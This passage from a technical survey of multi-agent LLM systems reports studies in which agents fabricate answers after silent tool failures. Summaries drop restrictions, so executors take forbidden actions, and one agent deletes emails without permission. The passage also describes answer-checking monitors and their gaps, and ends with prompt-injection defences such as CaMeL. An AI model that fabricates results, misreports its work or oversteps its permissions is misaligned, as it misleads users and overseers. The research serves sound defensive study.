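The overall fabrication rate depends on the mix of failures. Among unsignalled failures alone, the rate was 18.8%. The model did worst when text appeared in place of the answer. A response that repeats this text, such as "your balance is [REDACTED]", counts as a fabrication, although it would mislead a customer much less than an invented amount. The 45.3% rate therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the responses contained a false balance.

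The "no data" row, at 8.1%, is the closest match to "policy: null" in the refund example. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) reports a much higher rate for similar failures. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models with simulated business tools that returned a success status but empty, null, malformed or cut-off data. The models presented this as a real result in 56.6% of 396 valid responses.

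The two studies use different models and also distinguish fabricated from honest replies differently. Singh counts "there is no profile data available" as a fabrication and "I was unable to retrieve the profile" as honest. But a working database with no matching profile would return the same empty list, and the first reply would then be true. "Null" can therefore already be ambiguous in the raw tool output, before a summarizer processes it.

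Real services produce such results too. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent queries to live commercial services. In one people-search service, a search for the job level "vp" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned none, with a success status both times. The service simply didn't use the second term. When twelve models answered ordinary questions using such services, 94 runs ended with an empty result. In 41% of those runs the model told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% it invented a figure. Eleven runs included another attempt with a different search term, and none of them found the data. (The researchers are affiliated with the company whose gateway they used to reach the services.)

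*AgentCheck* (2026) is software for testing agents. Five agent setups passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to execute, but only 4.8 when the tool returned poor data.

### Nine frameworks and a required status line

Sethi and colleagues also read the default prompts of nine agent frameworks. None includes instructions for handling a tool error or an unusable result. They tested three of these prompts and found dishonesty rates of 24.67% for CrewAI, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 12.06% for smolagents. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex figures come from a different test procedure, so they are not directly comparable with the 14.10%. Developers usually add their own instructions, so a finished product may do better or worse than the default.

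The remedy was a short addition to the prompt that required the model to write a line before answering, giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. The model had to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% (97 responses) to 0.87% (6 responses). Of the paired responses, 92 improved and one got worse.

Two other instructions helped less. When the prompt told the model to verify the tool's result instead of relying on it, 4.51% of responses were dishonest. When the prompt kept the original instruction and added a request to verify, but named no failure status, the rate was 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. However, the status instruction also lists some of the failures used in the test, including nulls, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. The researchers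 checked the instruction on settings they had not used to choose it, but the failure types were the same, so it may work less well on failures it doesn't mention.

Adding it to the frameworks' prompts did help. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% in the held-out settings, and those of LlamaIndex and smolagents fell to 3.56% and 5.81% overall. But every tool in the benchmark fails, so these figures don't measure how often a model would write FAILED after a good result.

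Ordinary code can also read the status line. More than 99.6% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while 46% to 49% of the responses without a status line were fabrications, so a harness could hold back any response that lacks one.

### Half the rows, and a confident total

A status line is less likely to help when the data looks fine. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made the tools fail in nine ways. Every task had another route to the data. Four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each answer with the known correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable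 or gave no result.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one partial-data run, the task was to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned only half of the rows, which totaled $32,000. The missing rows held another $16,750, so the correct answer was $48,750. The agent reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows". That sum was correct for the rows it had received, but the claim that it covered all rows was false, and nothing in the tool's output supported it.

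Kaynar and colleagues attribute the fabrication to what they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees it, doesn't repeat the call or mention a problem, and builds its answer on that data. The runs don't fit the other explanation they considered, in which agents retry repeatedly and finally invent something under pressure. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. After receiving partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Repeating a call may not itself make an agent more honest, since a plain refusal of access may prompt both the repetition and the honest report.

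A more controlled test changed only what the tool returned, with the same tasks and the same point of failure:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% |

Agents did better when a tool returned no data than when it returned half of it, presumably because they noticed the gap and looked for another source. Whether the tool returned an empty result or an explicit message made much less difference.

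An error message makes an agent more likely to report a failure honestly, but doesn't guarantee it. Explicit errors led to far more fabrication in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues than in those by Sethi and colleagues, where the rate was zero. Kaynar and colleagues used tasks with several steps, so an agent that was denied one file could still build a wrong answer from others. They also counted every wrong answer, including those the agent would have given without any fault.

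Even the best model, DeepSeek-V4, fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data, compared with 5.5% of all faulted runs. An added instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the rate for partial data went from 38% to 40%. Such an instruction is little use to an agent that hasn't noticed that rows are missing. Reasoning before each action seems to help agents notice. Without it, fabrication rose to 25.6% overall and to 52% with partial data.

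### Checking the final answer in code

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. An early version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The final version relies mostly on code to check the answer:

1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears, the agent has to revise.
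2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before the monitor can reject a value as missing from the outputs, because a correct total may not appear in any of them.
4. A model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

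With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, correct answers were 54.7% and fabrications 13.4%. The improvement can't all be credited to the code, because the monitor also included Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, which could send advice once an error had appeared. One agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated less often but also gave fewer correct answers.

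The checks hardly help with the revenue example. Code adds up the rows the agent received, gets 32,000, and accepts the answer, because it compares the answer with the tool's output, which is incomplete. Across all runs with partial data, the full monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the fourth check the rate was 40.7%. The monitor did not intervene in 224 of the 324 runs. To catch this error, the code would need an independent fact, such as the number of rows in the file.

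### Search tools that can refuse

A database can report a timeout, but a search engine usually has no failure to report. It returns the passages closest to the query even when none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do when the search tool can refuse instead. They took 557 questions and deleted the passages that answered them from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The tool then returned either the remaining passages or one of five other responses. Three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, usually complied with a refusal. Their average rates of answering "unknown" or something similar were:

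| What the search tool returned | Declined to answer |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and a sentence explaining that the index may lack the information | 83.7% |
| The same, plus advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

With the explanation, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The warning had little effect because the agents could still see the passages and relied on them. The exact wording mattered most for Claude Haiku 4.5. On one of the two question sets, it declined to answer 25.3% of the time after an empty list and 69.6% of the time after the version with advice.

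Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to answer only 3.2% of the time after an explained refusal, and mostly answered from memory instead. When Opus 5.5 answered from memory, it was right about as often as it was wrong. With a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence, the two models declined more often, but still only 17.3% of the time. Search-R1, a model trained to search and rewarded only for correct answers, almost never declined. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

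The questions concerned public facts, which a strong model can often recall from training. A particular shop's refund policy may not have been in the training data, but the model could easily guess "30 days" from typical policies.

These refusals also depended on the experimenter knowing which passages were missing. Realistic detectors were much less accurate. With Qwen3-8B, a simple detector based on search scores refused 16% and 37% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets. A stricter detector that used a language model as a judge refused 61% and 71%, but it also refused 28% and 36% of the questions that the index could answer.

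### From "lookup failed" to "no restrictions apply"

None of these experiments tested a planner-finalizer system, so any conclusions drawn from them about that architecture are inferences. Their agents saw the raw tool output and could usually call the tool again, while a strict finalizer sees only what the summarizer kept.

Suppose the policy database times out while the system is handling order 4417:

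1. The tool returns "error: lookup failed". The executor passes this on correctly.
2. The summarizer has to fill in a field called "policy". It has no policy to enter, so it writes "null".
3. The finalizer reads the question, the amount of 240 dollars and the empty field. It takes the empty field to mean that the shop has set no conditions, and writes, "No restrictions apply, so you will receive a full refund of 240 dollars."

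The database signalled its failure, and the summary turned it into an unsignalled one. Under the first condition, Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest responses with their deployment prompt, and under the second they found some for every type of failure. A finalizer may do worse than their model did, because it can't see the tool's reply or the query behind it. A required OK or FAILED line would not help much at this point either. The finalizer would have to guess the status from "null", so the line belongs with the executor or another agent that reads the tool's output. (A summary can also drop a restriction or caveat from a lookup that succeeded.)

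The same architecture could instead make the answer more likely to disclose a failed lookup. If the tool returned a success status with unreadable text, the summarizer could write "policy lookup failed", and the finalizer could report that failure. A single agent would have to infer the failure from the raw output. Whether the handoff helps or harms depends largely on what the state can record about a lookup besides its value, such as whether it failed.

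### Status, completeness and source

Three extra fields would prevent the false promise about order 4417, or at least make it easy to catch:

| | Amount | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 240 | None |
| Status | Resolved | Lookup error: timeout |
| Completeness | One matching order, all fields returned | Unknown |
| Source | Order database, order 4417 | Policy database, category "lamps" |

The status field distinguishes cases that "null" lumps together. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what business agents may do, uses four statuses for each piece of evidence: resolved, empty match, lookup error and stale. If a required item is not resolved, the agent must name it and either decline or pass the case to a person. In the refund system, the finalizer would write that the system found the order but the policy lookup failed. The planner should also receive the status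 so it can request another lookup.

"Empty match" means that the lookup worked and found nothing, but a policy may still exist that the database doesn't cover. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of how models handle missing facts, allows a definite "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. If a customer bought a lamp, an empty match in a database of all the shop's refund policies would meet this condition, but an empty match in a database that covers only electronics would not. The completeness field therefore has to record what the database covers.

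It also has to record how much of the available data the tool returned. If "rows read: half" appeared next to the revenue figure, a finalizer could at least call 32,000 a partial total. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) describes a similar error, in which a tool returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records". *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that a lookup that returns only the first match doesn't show whether there is a second, while a total count does.

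The source field helps when the status is correct but the query was wrong. The search for "vice_president" ran without error, so its status would be "empty match", but a reader who can see the search term could question it. If the executor had looked up the refund policy under "electronics", the source field would show the wrong category next to an order for a lamp.

Some evidence suggests that keeping such information helps, though it doesn't come from a system with a strict finalizer. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a data-analysis system that stores the source, scope and coverage of what it retrieves and checks later steps against these records. The system made 289 silent errors on 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for an earlier system. Removing either the stored evidence or the checks increased errors.

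But a status field helps only if it is filled in correctly. In *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), agents in several business roles handled a customer's request for a discount. The first error in the record of the decision appeared most often in the customer database's status field, in 41 of 150 runs. The field was typed and well formed, but an agent had written the wrong status into it. In 38 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval.

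Letting the harness copy the status from the tool's response is safer, since the harness already has it. Tools don't report every failure, so the harness also needs to check the content. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a harness that tests every result against rules, some learned from the tool's normal responses. If a result fails a reliable check, the harness withholds the affected values and reports to the agent which ones it could not verify.

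Withholding the value may matter as much as reporting the problem. In the search experiment, a warning above irrelevant passages barely changed the agents' behavior, while a refusal without passages changed it a great deal. A finalizer that receives "32,000, partial" may likewise report 32,000 and omit "partial". To keep partial results usable without presenting them as complete, the harness could put them in a separate field that the finalizer may use only with a fixed phrase, such as "based on half of the records".

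### A direct test

A direct test could rerun only the finalizer on stored runs, as suggested earlier for ablations, but with a known fault in the policy lookup and four versions of the input:

- the full trajectory
- the summarizer's usual state, with "null" for anything missing
- that state with status, completeness and source fields written by code
- that state with the same fields written by the summarizer

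Each version would need the same mix of lookups. Some should return a complete policy, and some should correctly find that no policy exists. Others should return an error, a success status with no data, or a policy that is cut off partway. Graders would count correct answers, honest reports of failure, false claims and omissions.

If false claims rose when the usual state replaced the full trajectory, and fell again when code wrote the fields, the missing status would be a likely cause. If they stayed high, the finalizer would either not be using the fields or lack some other detail. The fields might make the condensed state safer than the full trajectory, particularly for unsignalled failures, which agents reading raw output often miss. Comparing the last two versions would measure how often the summarizer fills in the fields wrongly.

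A second test would have to run the whole system live, because stored results can't show how the planner would respond to a status. It might repeat the lookup or find the policy elsewhere. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of how to run such tests, warns that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can differ in what the agent learned after the fault. A later tool call may have revealed the correct value in time in one run but not in the other. If both runs ended in a false promise to the customer, the system ignored good evidence in the first and guessed without any in the second.

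## Experiments on what summaries leave out

Even when every lookup succeeds, a summarizer can leave out something the finalizer needs. Suppose the policy lookup for order 4417 returns a complete answer: the customer gets her 240 dollars back, but only after the warehouse inspects the lamp, and staff must not name the supplier to customers. The summarizer writes "policy: full refund" and "supplier: Halden". Both entries are accurate, but a finalizer that reads only these lines could promise the money too early and name the supplier. In several experiments from 2026, summaries kept names, amounts and decisions much more reliably than the conditions, restrictions and doubts attached to them.

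### Facts without their restrictions

For *Facts Without Rules* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues wrote 36 short scenarios in seven fields, including scheduling, human resources and customer support. Each scenario contains facts the next agent needs, a sensitive fact it doesn't need, and "boundary markers", phrases that limit how an agent may use the information. The 72 markers are made up of 24 limits on the audience ("for the coordinator only"), 24 bans on disclosure ("do not include in the final report"), 14 hedges ("not confirmed") and 10 statements of ownership ("Alex told me this privately").

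The material could reach the next agent in four ways. An agent summarised it, forwarded it to a separate summarizer, retrieved it from shared memory, or turned it directly into a report. The researchers also varied the format of the handoff. A judge model then compared each handoff with the original and gave every marker a score m: 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out. Boundary survival is the average over the n markers in a scenario:

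σ_b = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_n) / n

Operational survival, σ_op, is the same average for the facts the next agent needs. A boundary score of 0.57 therefore doesn't mean 57% of the restrictions survived intact. The judge agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 sampled items.

Wang and colleagues also applied these measures to 493 records of single agents using tools, taken from PrivacyLens, a dataset by other researchers. These are the boundary survival scores:

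| Format of the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B | PrivacyLens records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free summary | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Short free summary | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Free summary, with an instruction to keep markers | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Template with separate sections | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Typed fields | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
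| One sentence of at most 25 words | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Not tested |

The facts needed for the task scored at least 0.95 in every case. The study's abstract gives boundary survival as about 0.80 in free summaries and 0.57 under the 25-word limit, but the 0.80 figure fits only DeepSeek. The other two models kept nearly all the markers in free summaries.

They had plenty of room to do so, since the scenarios average only 29 words and GPT-5-mini's free summaries were about three times as long as the originals. The PrivacyLens records are a better test of condensing, because free summaries cut their length by 45% and short ones by 80%. In 41% of the handoffs from those records, the facts scored above 0.9 and the restrictions below 0.7.

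Under the 25-word limit, between 25% and 39% of markers disappeared altogether, but no needed facts did. Scores varied widely by type of marker. GPT-5-mini scored 0.81 on audience limits and 0.87 on disclosure bans, but 0.48 on hedges and 0.29 on ownership statements. DeepSeek scored lower on the last two, at 0.38 and 0.08. A flagship model scored 0.98 on facts but only 0.53 on markers, so a stronger model may not solve the problem.

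Wang and colleagues tested whether models drop restrictions because they treat them as background. Relabelling the same markers from "context" to "instructions" changed boundary survival by no more than about 0.07 in either direction. The cause of the loss is still unclear.

Longer relays lose similar information. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a news article about library renovations through 100 Gemini 3.0 Flash agents, each told to share the important parts with the next. Over 100 runs, an average of 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. People, places and organisations lasted longest, while hedges, quotations and supporting details such as percentages soon disappeared. The count barely changed when a final agent rewrote the message for a human reader. People who read relayed texts found them more credible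 and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

Doubts can also turn into assertions. In a medical example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), repeated paraphrasing turned a statement that there "could be" fluid around the lungs into one that fluid "may be present", and then into one that it is present. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that structured fields can have the same effect. An agent that hesitated between two refund policies and one that was certain would both write "policy: full refund", and the tidy field looks as if someone has checked it. In their tests, models were less overconfident when the handoff also carried a signal of uncertainty.

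### How explicit a restriction has to be

Losing a restriction does harm only if a later agent then breaks it. Wang and colleagues tested this with handoffs that always contained the sensitive fact and differed only in how they worded the restriction. Each figure is the share of 48 outputs that disclosed the fact:

| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
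| None | 92% | 79% | 73% |
| "Use discretion" | 73% | 50% | 38% |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| The fact "is confidential" | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| "Do not disclose" the fact | 4% | 4% | 2% |

Replacing a vague appeal to discretion with a polite request about disclosure reduced leaks the most. These counts include only exact phrases and listed equivalents. When a judge model also counted paraphrases and hints, information leaked in 92%, 75% and 65% of cases under "use discretion", but leaks still fell sharply with the polite request.

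The researchers then tried a typed field listing the permitted audiences for each fact. They filled it in from their own annotations, so it was correct by construction. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked in none of 48 outputs and Qwen in four. When the researchers reversed the field's meaning, the leaks rose to 44, 38 and 35, about as many as with no restriction. Even a misspelled field name led to between 14 and 23 leaks. The two main models leaked two or three times in 48 outputs when 5% of the audience labels were wrong, and 11 and 15 times when 30% were wrong.

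A clearly worded sentence protected the sensitive fact about as well as the correct field did, but the field is more practical because ordinary code can read it. In the refund system, the harness could use the field to remove the supplier's name before the finalizer runs.

In a control without a handoff, a single agent read the original transcript, including the full restrictions, and leaked in 20 of 48 outputs with GPT-5-mini and 11 with DeepSeek. When a handoff passed on the sensitive fact with an explicit restriction, the next agent leaked only twice with GPT-5-mini and once with DeepSeek. But the researchers had written that restriction into the handoff, so the comparison doesn't include the risk that a summarizer drops it. In another test, where the models wrote the free summaries themselves, 8 of 48 outputs leaked with GPT-5-mini and 9 with DeepSeek. These counts are still lower than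 with the transcript, perhaps partly because some summaries left out the sensitive fact as well as the restriction. The flagship model leaked only once in 48 outputs when it read the transcript, so full access may be less of a problem for stronger models.

### Stop conditions that become caveats

A summary can mention a restriction without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer finds that a document can't be sent to a vendor yet because it lacks the required security approval. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not delay the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send anyway. Similarly, if a summarizer changed "no refund before inspection" to "inspection to follow", the finalizer might well promise the refund.

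Each task in the study has fixed permissions and one unresolved blocker, such as a missing approval. In all 1,296 runs, a reviewer with the full context had correctly identified the blocker. A separate model call wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action without seeing the full policy. Sun and colleagues used three outcome measures:

- Preservation: the handoff still makes the action depend on resolving the blocker.
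- Deactivation: the handoff weakens, defers or omits the blocker.
- Forbidden action: the executor requests something the permissions rule out.

They compared different ways of writing the handoff with matched controls that stated the blocker directly, using the same tasks and models.

| How the handoff treated the blocker | Preserved | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly (all matched controls) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
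| Put a deadline first | 65.8% | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Left the approval to the next owner | 23.3% | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it over several steps | 2.8% | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it in a format that keeps its fields | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 33.3% | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 23.6% | 76.4% | 33.3% |

The experimenters chose conditions that push the writer towards weakening a blocker, so these results don't estimate how often ordinary summaries lose one. They also instructed the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to treat caveats as a reason to stop, so it was partly following instructions when it went ahead after a handoff had turned a blocker into a caveat. The models varied widely, with average deactivation rates of 16% to 70% across the six main configurations.

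Sun and colleagues then replayed 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, with each of two executors. Without repairs, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. The researchers restored four items: the order to stop, the missing prerequisite, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. Recognition rose to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell to zero.

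Telling the executor to check for authorisation, without changing the handoffs, also prevented most of the forbidden actions, cutting the rate to 1.6%. On a test that scores only the final action, this fix would do almost as well as the repair. But the handoff would still weaken or omit the blocker for any other agent that read it later.

The order to stop was the most useful single item. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only that order reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing prerequisite reduced it to 73.4%. For the refund system, this suggests writing "refund: blocked until inspection" and not just "inspection: outstanding".

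### What the writer has not yet understood

In these studies, the summarizer could have copied the information from its input. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) examined knowledge that agents first had to work out for themselves, using 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. An agent has to discover by trying things that two of the lamps indicate the right dial settings and that one button starts a timed operation.

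In each "life", an agent plays until it reaches the goal, breaks a fatal rule or runs out of moves, and it scores from 0 to 5. The next life has the same rules but a different starting arrangement, so remembering the exact sequence of moves doesn't help. The designer of each world wrote down all its rules in a note of at most 300 characters. Agents that received this note averaged at least 4.6, so they could act on rules written that briefly.

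Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. At each of the seven handoffs, the next agent received only a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. Over the last four lives, their gains from experience were 19% to 48% smaller than the single agent's. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain scored about as well as the single agent had in its fourth life.

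Two more chains helped to locate the loss. In one, each new agent read the complete record of earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, it still received a 300-character note, but the agent writing the note could read the complete record. These are the results for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol on the ten worlds where it lost the most:

| What the player reads | What the note's writer reads | Average score |
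|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The complete record | 3.47 |
| The complete record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own full history | No note | 4.24 |

If M is the score of the single agent, R that of the ordinary chain, C that of the chain whose writers read the record, and F that of the chain whose players read it, then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

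Repeatedly writing summaries from summaries accounts for 1.82 of the total loss of 2.59, or 70%. Compressing the record once accounts for 0.82, and changing agents for −0.05. These ten worlds had the largest losses, so the figures are probably higher than usual. Across all 56 worlds, letting the writer read the record recovered 0.39 of a loss of 0.64.

Liu's explanation is that agents record conclusions in their notes. Some rules become clear only when an agent compares several lives. An agent that has seen only one life may not know what a useful observation means, so it leaves the observation out, and the next agent can't combine it with its own. The notes support this explanation. With gpt-6.1-sol, a fact stated correctly in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. In worlds that the single agent solved within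 two lives, the chain lost almost nothing.

A similar problem could arise if the shop's policy database returned nothing for products added in the past week. One empty reply would look like a missing policy, and a reader could detect the fault only by comparing several lookups. If the summarizer had reduced each lookup to "policy: null" and dropped the dates, nobody reading the state could make that comparison. This matters little for a single refund question, but much more for a long investigation in which the summarizer keeps updating an earlier state.

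### The cost of taking over unfinished work

A poor summary can also make the next agent repeat work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, use that term for the extra effort an agent spends when its predecessor's record is missing or inadequate. (The handoff tax, by contrast, counts extra errors.) They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks. A second agent then continued from the same files, with one of four accounts of the earlier work. Effort here is the median number of model actions and tool results:

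| Account of the earlier work | Qwen: solved | Qwen: effort | Devstral: solved | Devstral: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the files | 46.4% | 99 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Raw log | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Free summary | 51.4% | 53 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 44.8% | 125 |

With the raw log, the first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, almost nine times as long as with the notes. Even so, the log halved Qwen's total input compared with having only the files, because the agent had much less to rediscover. Both kinds of notes reduced Qwen's total input even more than the log did, although these totals don't include writing the notes.

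The success rates include many cases where the first agent had already solved the task and the second only had to leave the solution alone. Among the 110 handoffs with unfinished work, free summaries raised Devstral's success from 13.6% to 16.4%, while the raw log raised it to 24.5%. A third model, Gemma, did slightly worse with either kind of notes than with none. Qwen did best with free summaries, so the raw log is not always better.

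KC and Budathoki found that some notes kept the overall story but left out an exact test command or a warning. In one task, the structured notes did not make clear whether the earlier tests had passed. The agent given those notes failed, while the agents given the free-form summary or the raw log succeeded. A coding agent can often fill such gaps by opening files and rerunning tests, but a strict finalizer cannot.

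### Comparing the remedies

The right remedy depends on whether the summarizer left out something it could identify as important or failed to identify it. Longer summaries help in both cases, up to a point. Raising the limit from 25 to 40 words increased boundary survival from 0.69 to 0.92 with GPT-5-mini and from 0.58 to 0.77 with DeepSeek. In Liu's ten worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 with notes of 300 characters, 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, but no better with 3,000. Liu suggests that longer notes have room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

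Instructions to preserve information help only if the writer can identify what to preserve. On the PrivacyLens records, boundary survival rose from 0.47 to 0.67 when the writer was told to keep restrictions. Liu's agents gained little from being told to revise the inherited note, and nothing from being told to mark which rules they had verified or to keep a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open ideas. With 600 characters, the ledger lowered the score from 2.48 to 1.95.

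In Wang and colleagues' comparison, templates scored slightly higher than typed fields on the PrivacyLens records (0.79 against 0.73). In the coding study, structured notes were no better overall than free summaries. Fixed fields did better with Sun and colleagues' blockers, which always have the same four parts.

Another option is to store restrictions separately from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied single agents that replace a long history with a summary when their context fills up. The summaries kept only 17% of the users' standing instructions, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". The researchers had a small model copy such instructions from the user's messages into a separate list, which the system attached to the summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the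 share of responses that followed the instruction rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

An agent can still ignore an instruction it has received. In a test with an email inbox, the agent deleted messages without permission in 30 of 100 sessions after its history had been summarised, and in none before. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced this only to 13. Code that blocks important actions is safer than a reminder.

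Access to the original record produced some of the largest gains in both Liu's worlds and the coding tasks, but the finalizer doesn't have to read the record itself. In Liu's experiment, a 300-character note written with access to the record worked about as well as a 1,500-character note written without it. A developer could do the same by storing the full trajectory and having the summarizer write each new state from it, instead of updating the previous state. The finalizer's prompt would stay short, though the summarizer would have to read a longer record each time. A weaker summarizer may also benefit less. With gpt-5.6-terra, writing from the record recovered only 40% of the loss on the model's ten worst worlds.

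## Tests of planners shielded from hostile text

The missing and wrong information discussed so far came from accidents, poor summaries or an experimenter, but someone outside the system can also plant text for an agent to read. In a prompt injection, a model mistakes text in a web page, email or other document for an instruction and acts on it. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data. An agent with tools might then send a message or make a payment the user never requested.

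Keeping untrusted text away from the planner can prevent this. The evidence for this benefit is stronger than for most other benefits that developers expect from dividing the work. But shielding the planner protects the system's choice of actions much better than the accuracy of its answer.

### What a fixed plan guarantees

Suppose the shop in the refund example is a marketplace where outside sellers write their own refund policies, and one policy contains an instruction aimed at AI agents. A planner that reads each result before choosing the next step might follow that instruction. If the planner had written both lookups in advance, as ReWOO's planner does, the harness would run only those two lookups, whatever the policy contained.

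A planner that can order a new lookup after seeing the results lacks this protection. Adding a summarizer between the results and the planner doesn't restore it if the summary is free text, because the summary may still contain a hostile instruction.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

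| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never reads their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any results | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted output, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
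| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Distort the quarantined model's output |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before a model writes the reply | Influence the tool call made before the deletion |

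Context minimisation guards against hostile text in the user's own message, which may have been copied unknowingly from a website. It conflicts with the usual practice of giving the finalizer the user's question, though a developer could pass on a cleaned-up version instead.

The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others introduced in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a Python program that calls tools and stores their results in variables. The privileged model never sees what the variables contain. To interpret untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and only returns a value. For the refund question, the program might store the seller's policy page in one variable,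 have the quarantined model extract the refund rule from it, and store that rule in another variable.

This design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means a run can follow only the paths already in the program. Untrusted text may affect which path the run takes, but it cannot add a new one. The guarantee does not cover the values of variables, so CaMeL also records where each value came from. Developers can then add policies that block tool calls with unsuitable arguments, such as an email that would send private data to an unauthorised recipient.

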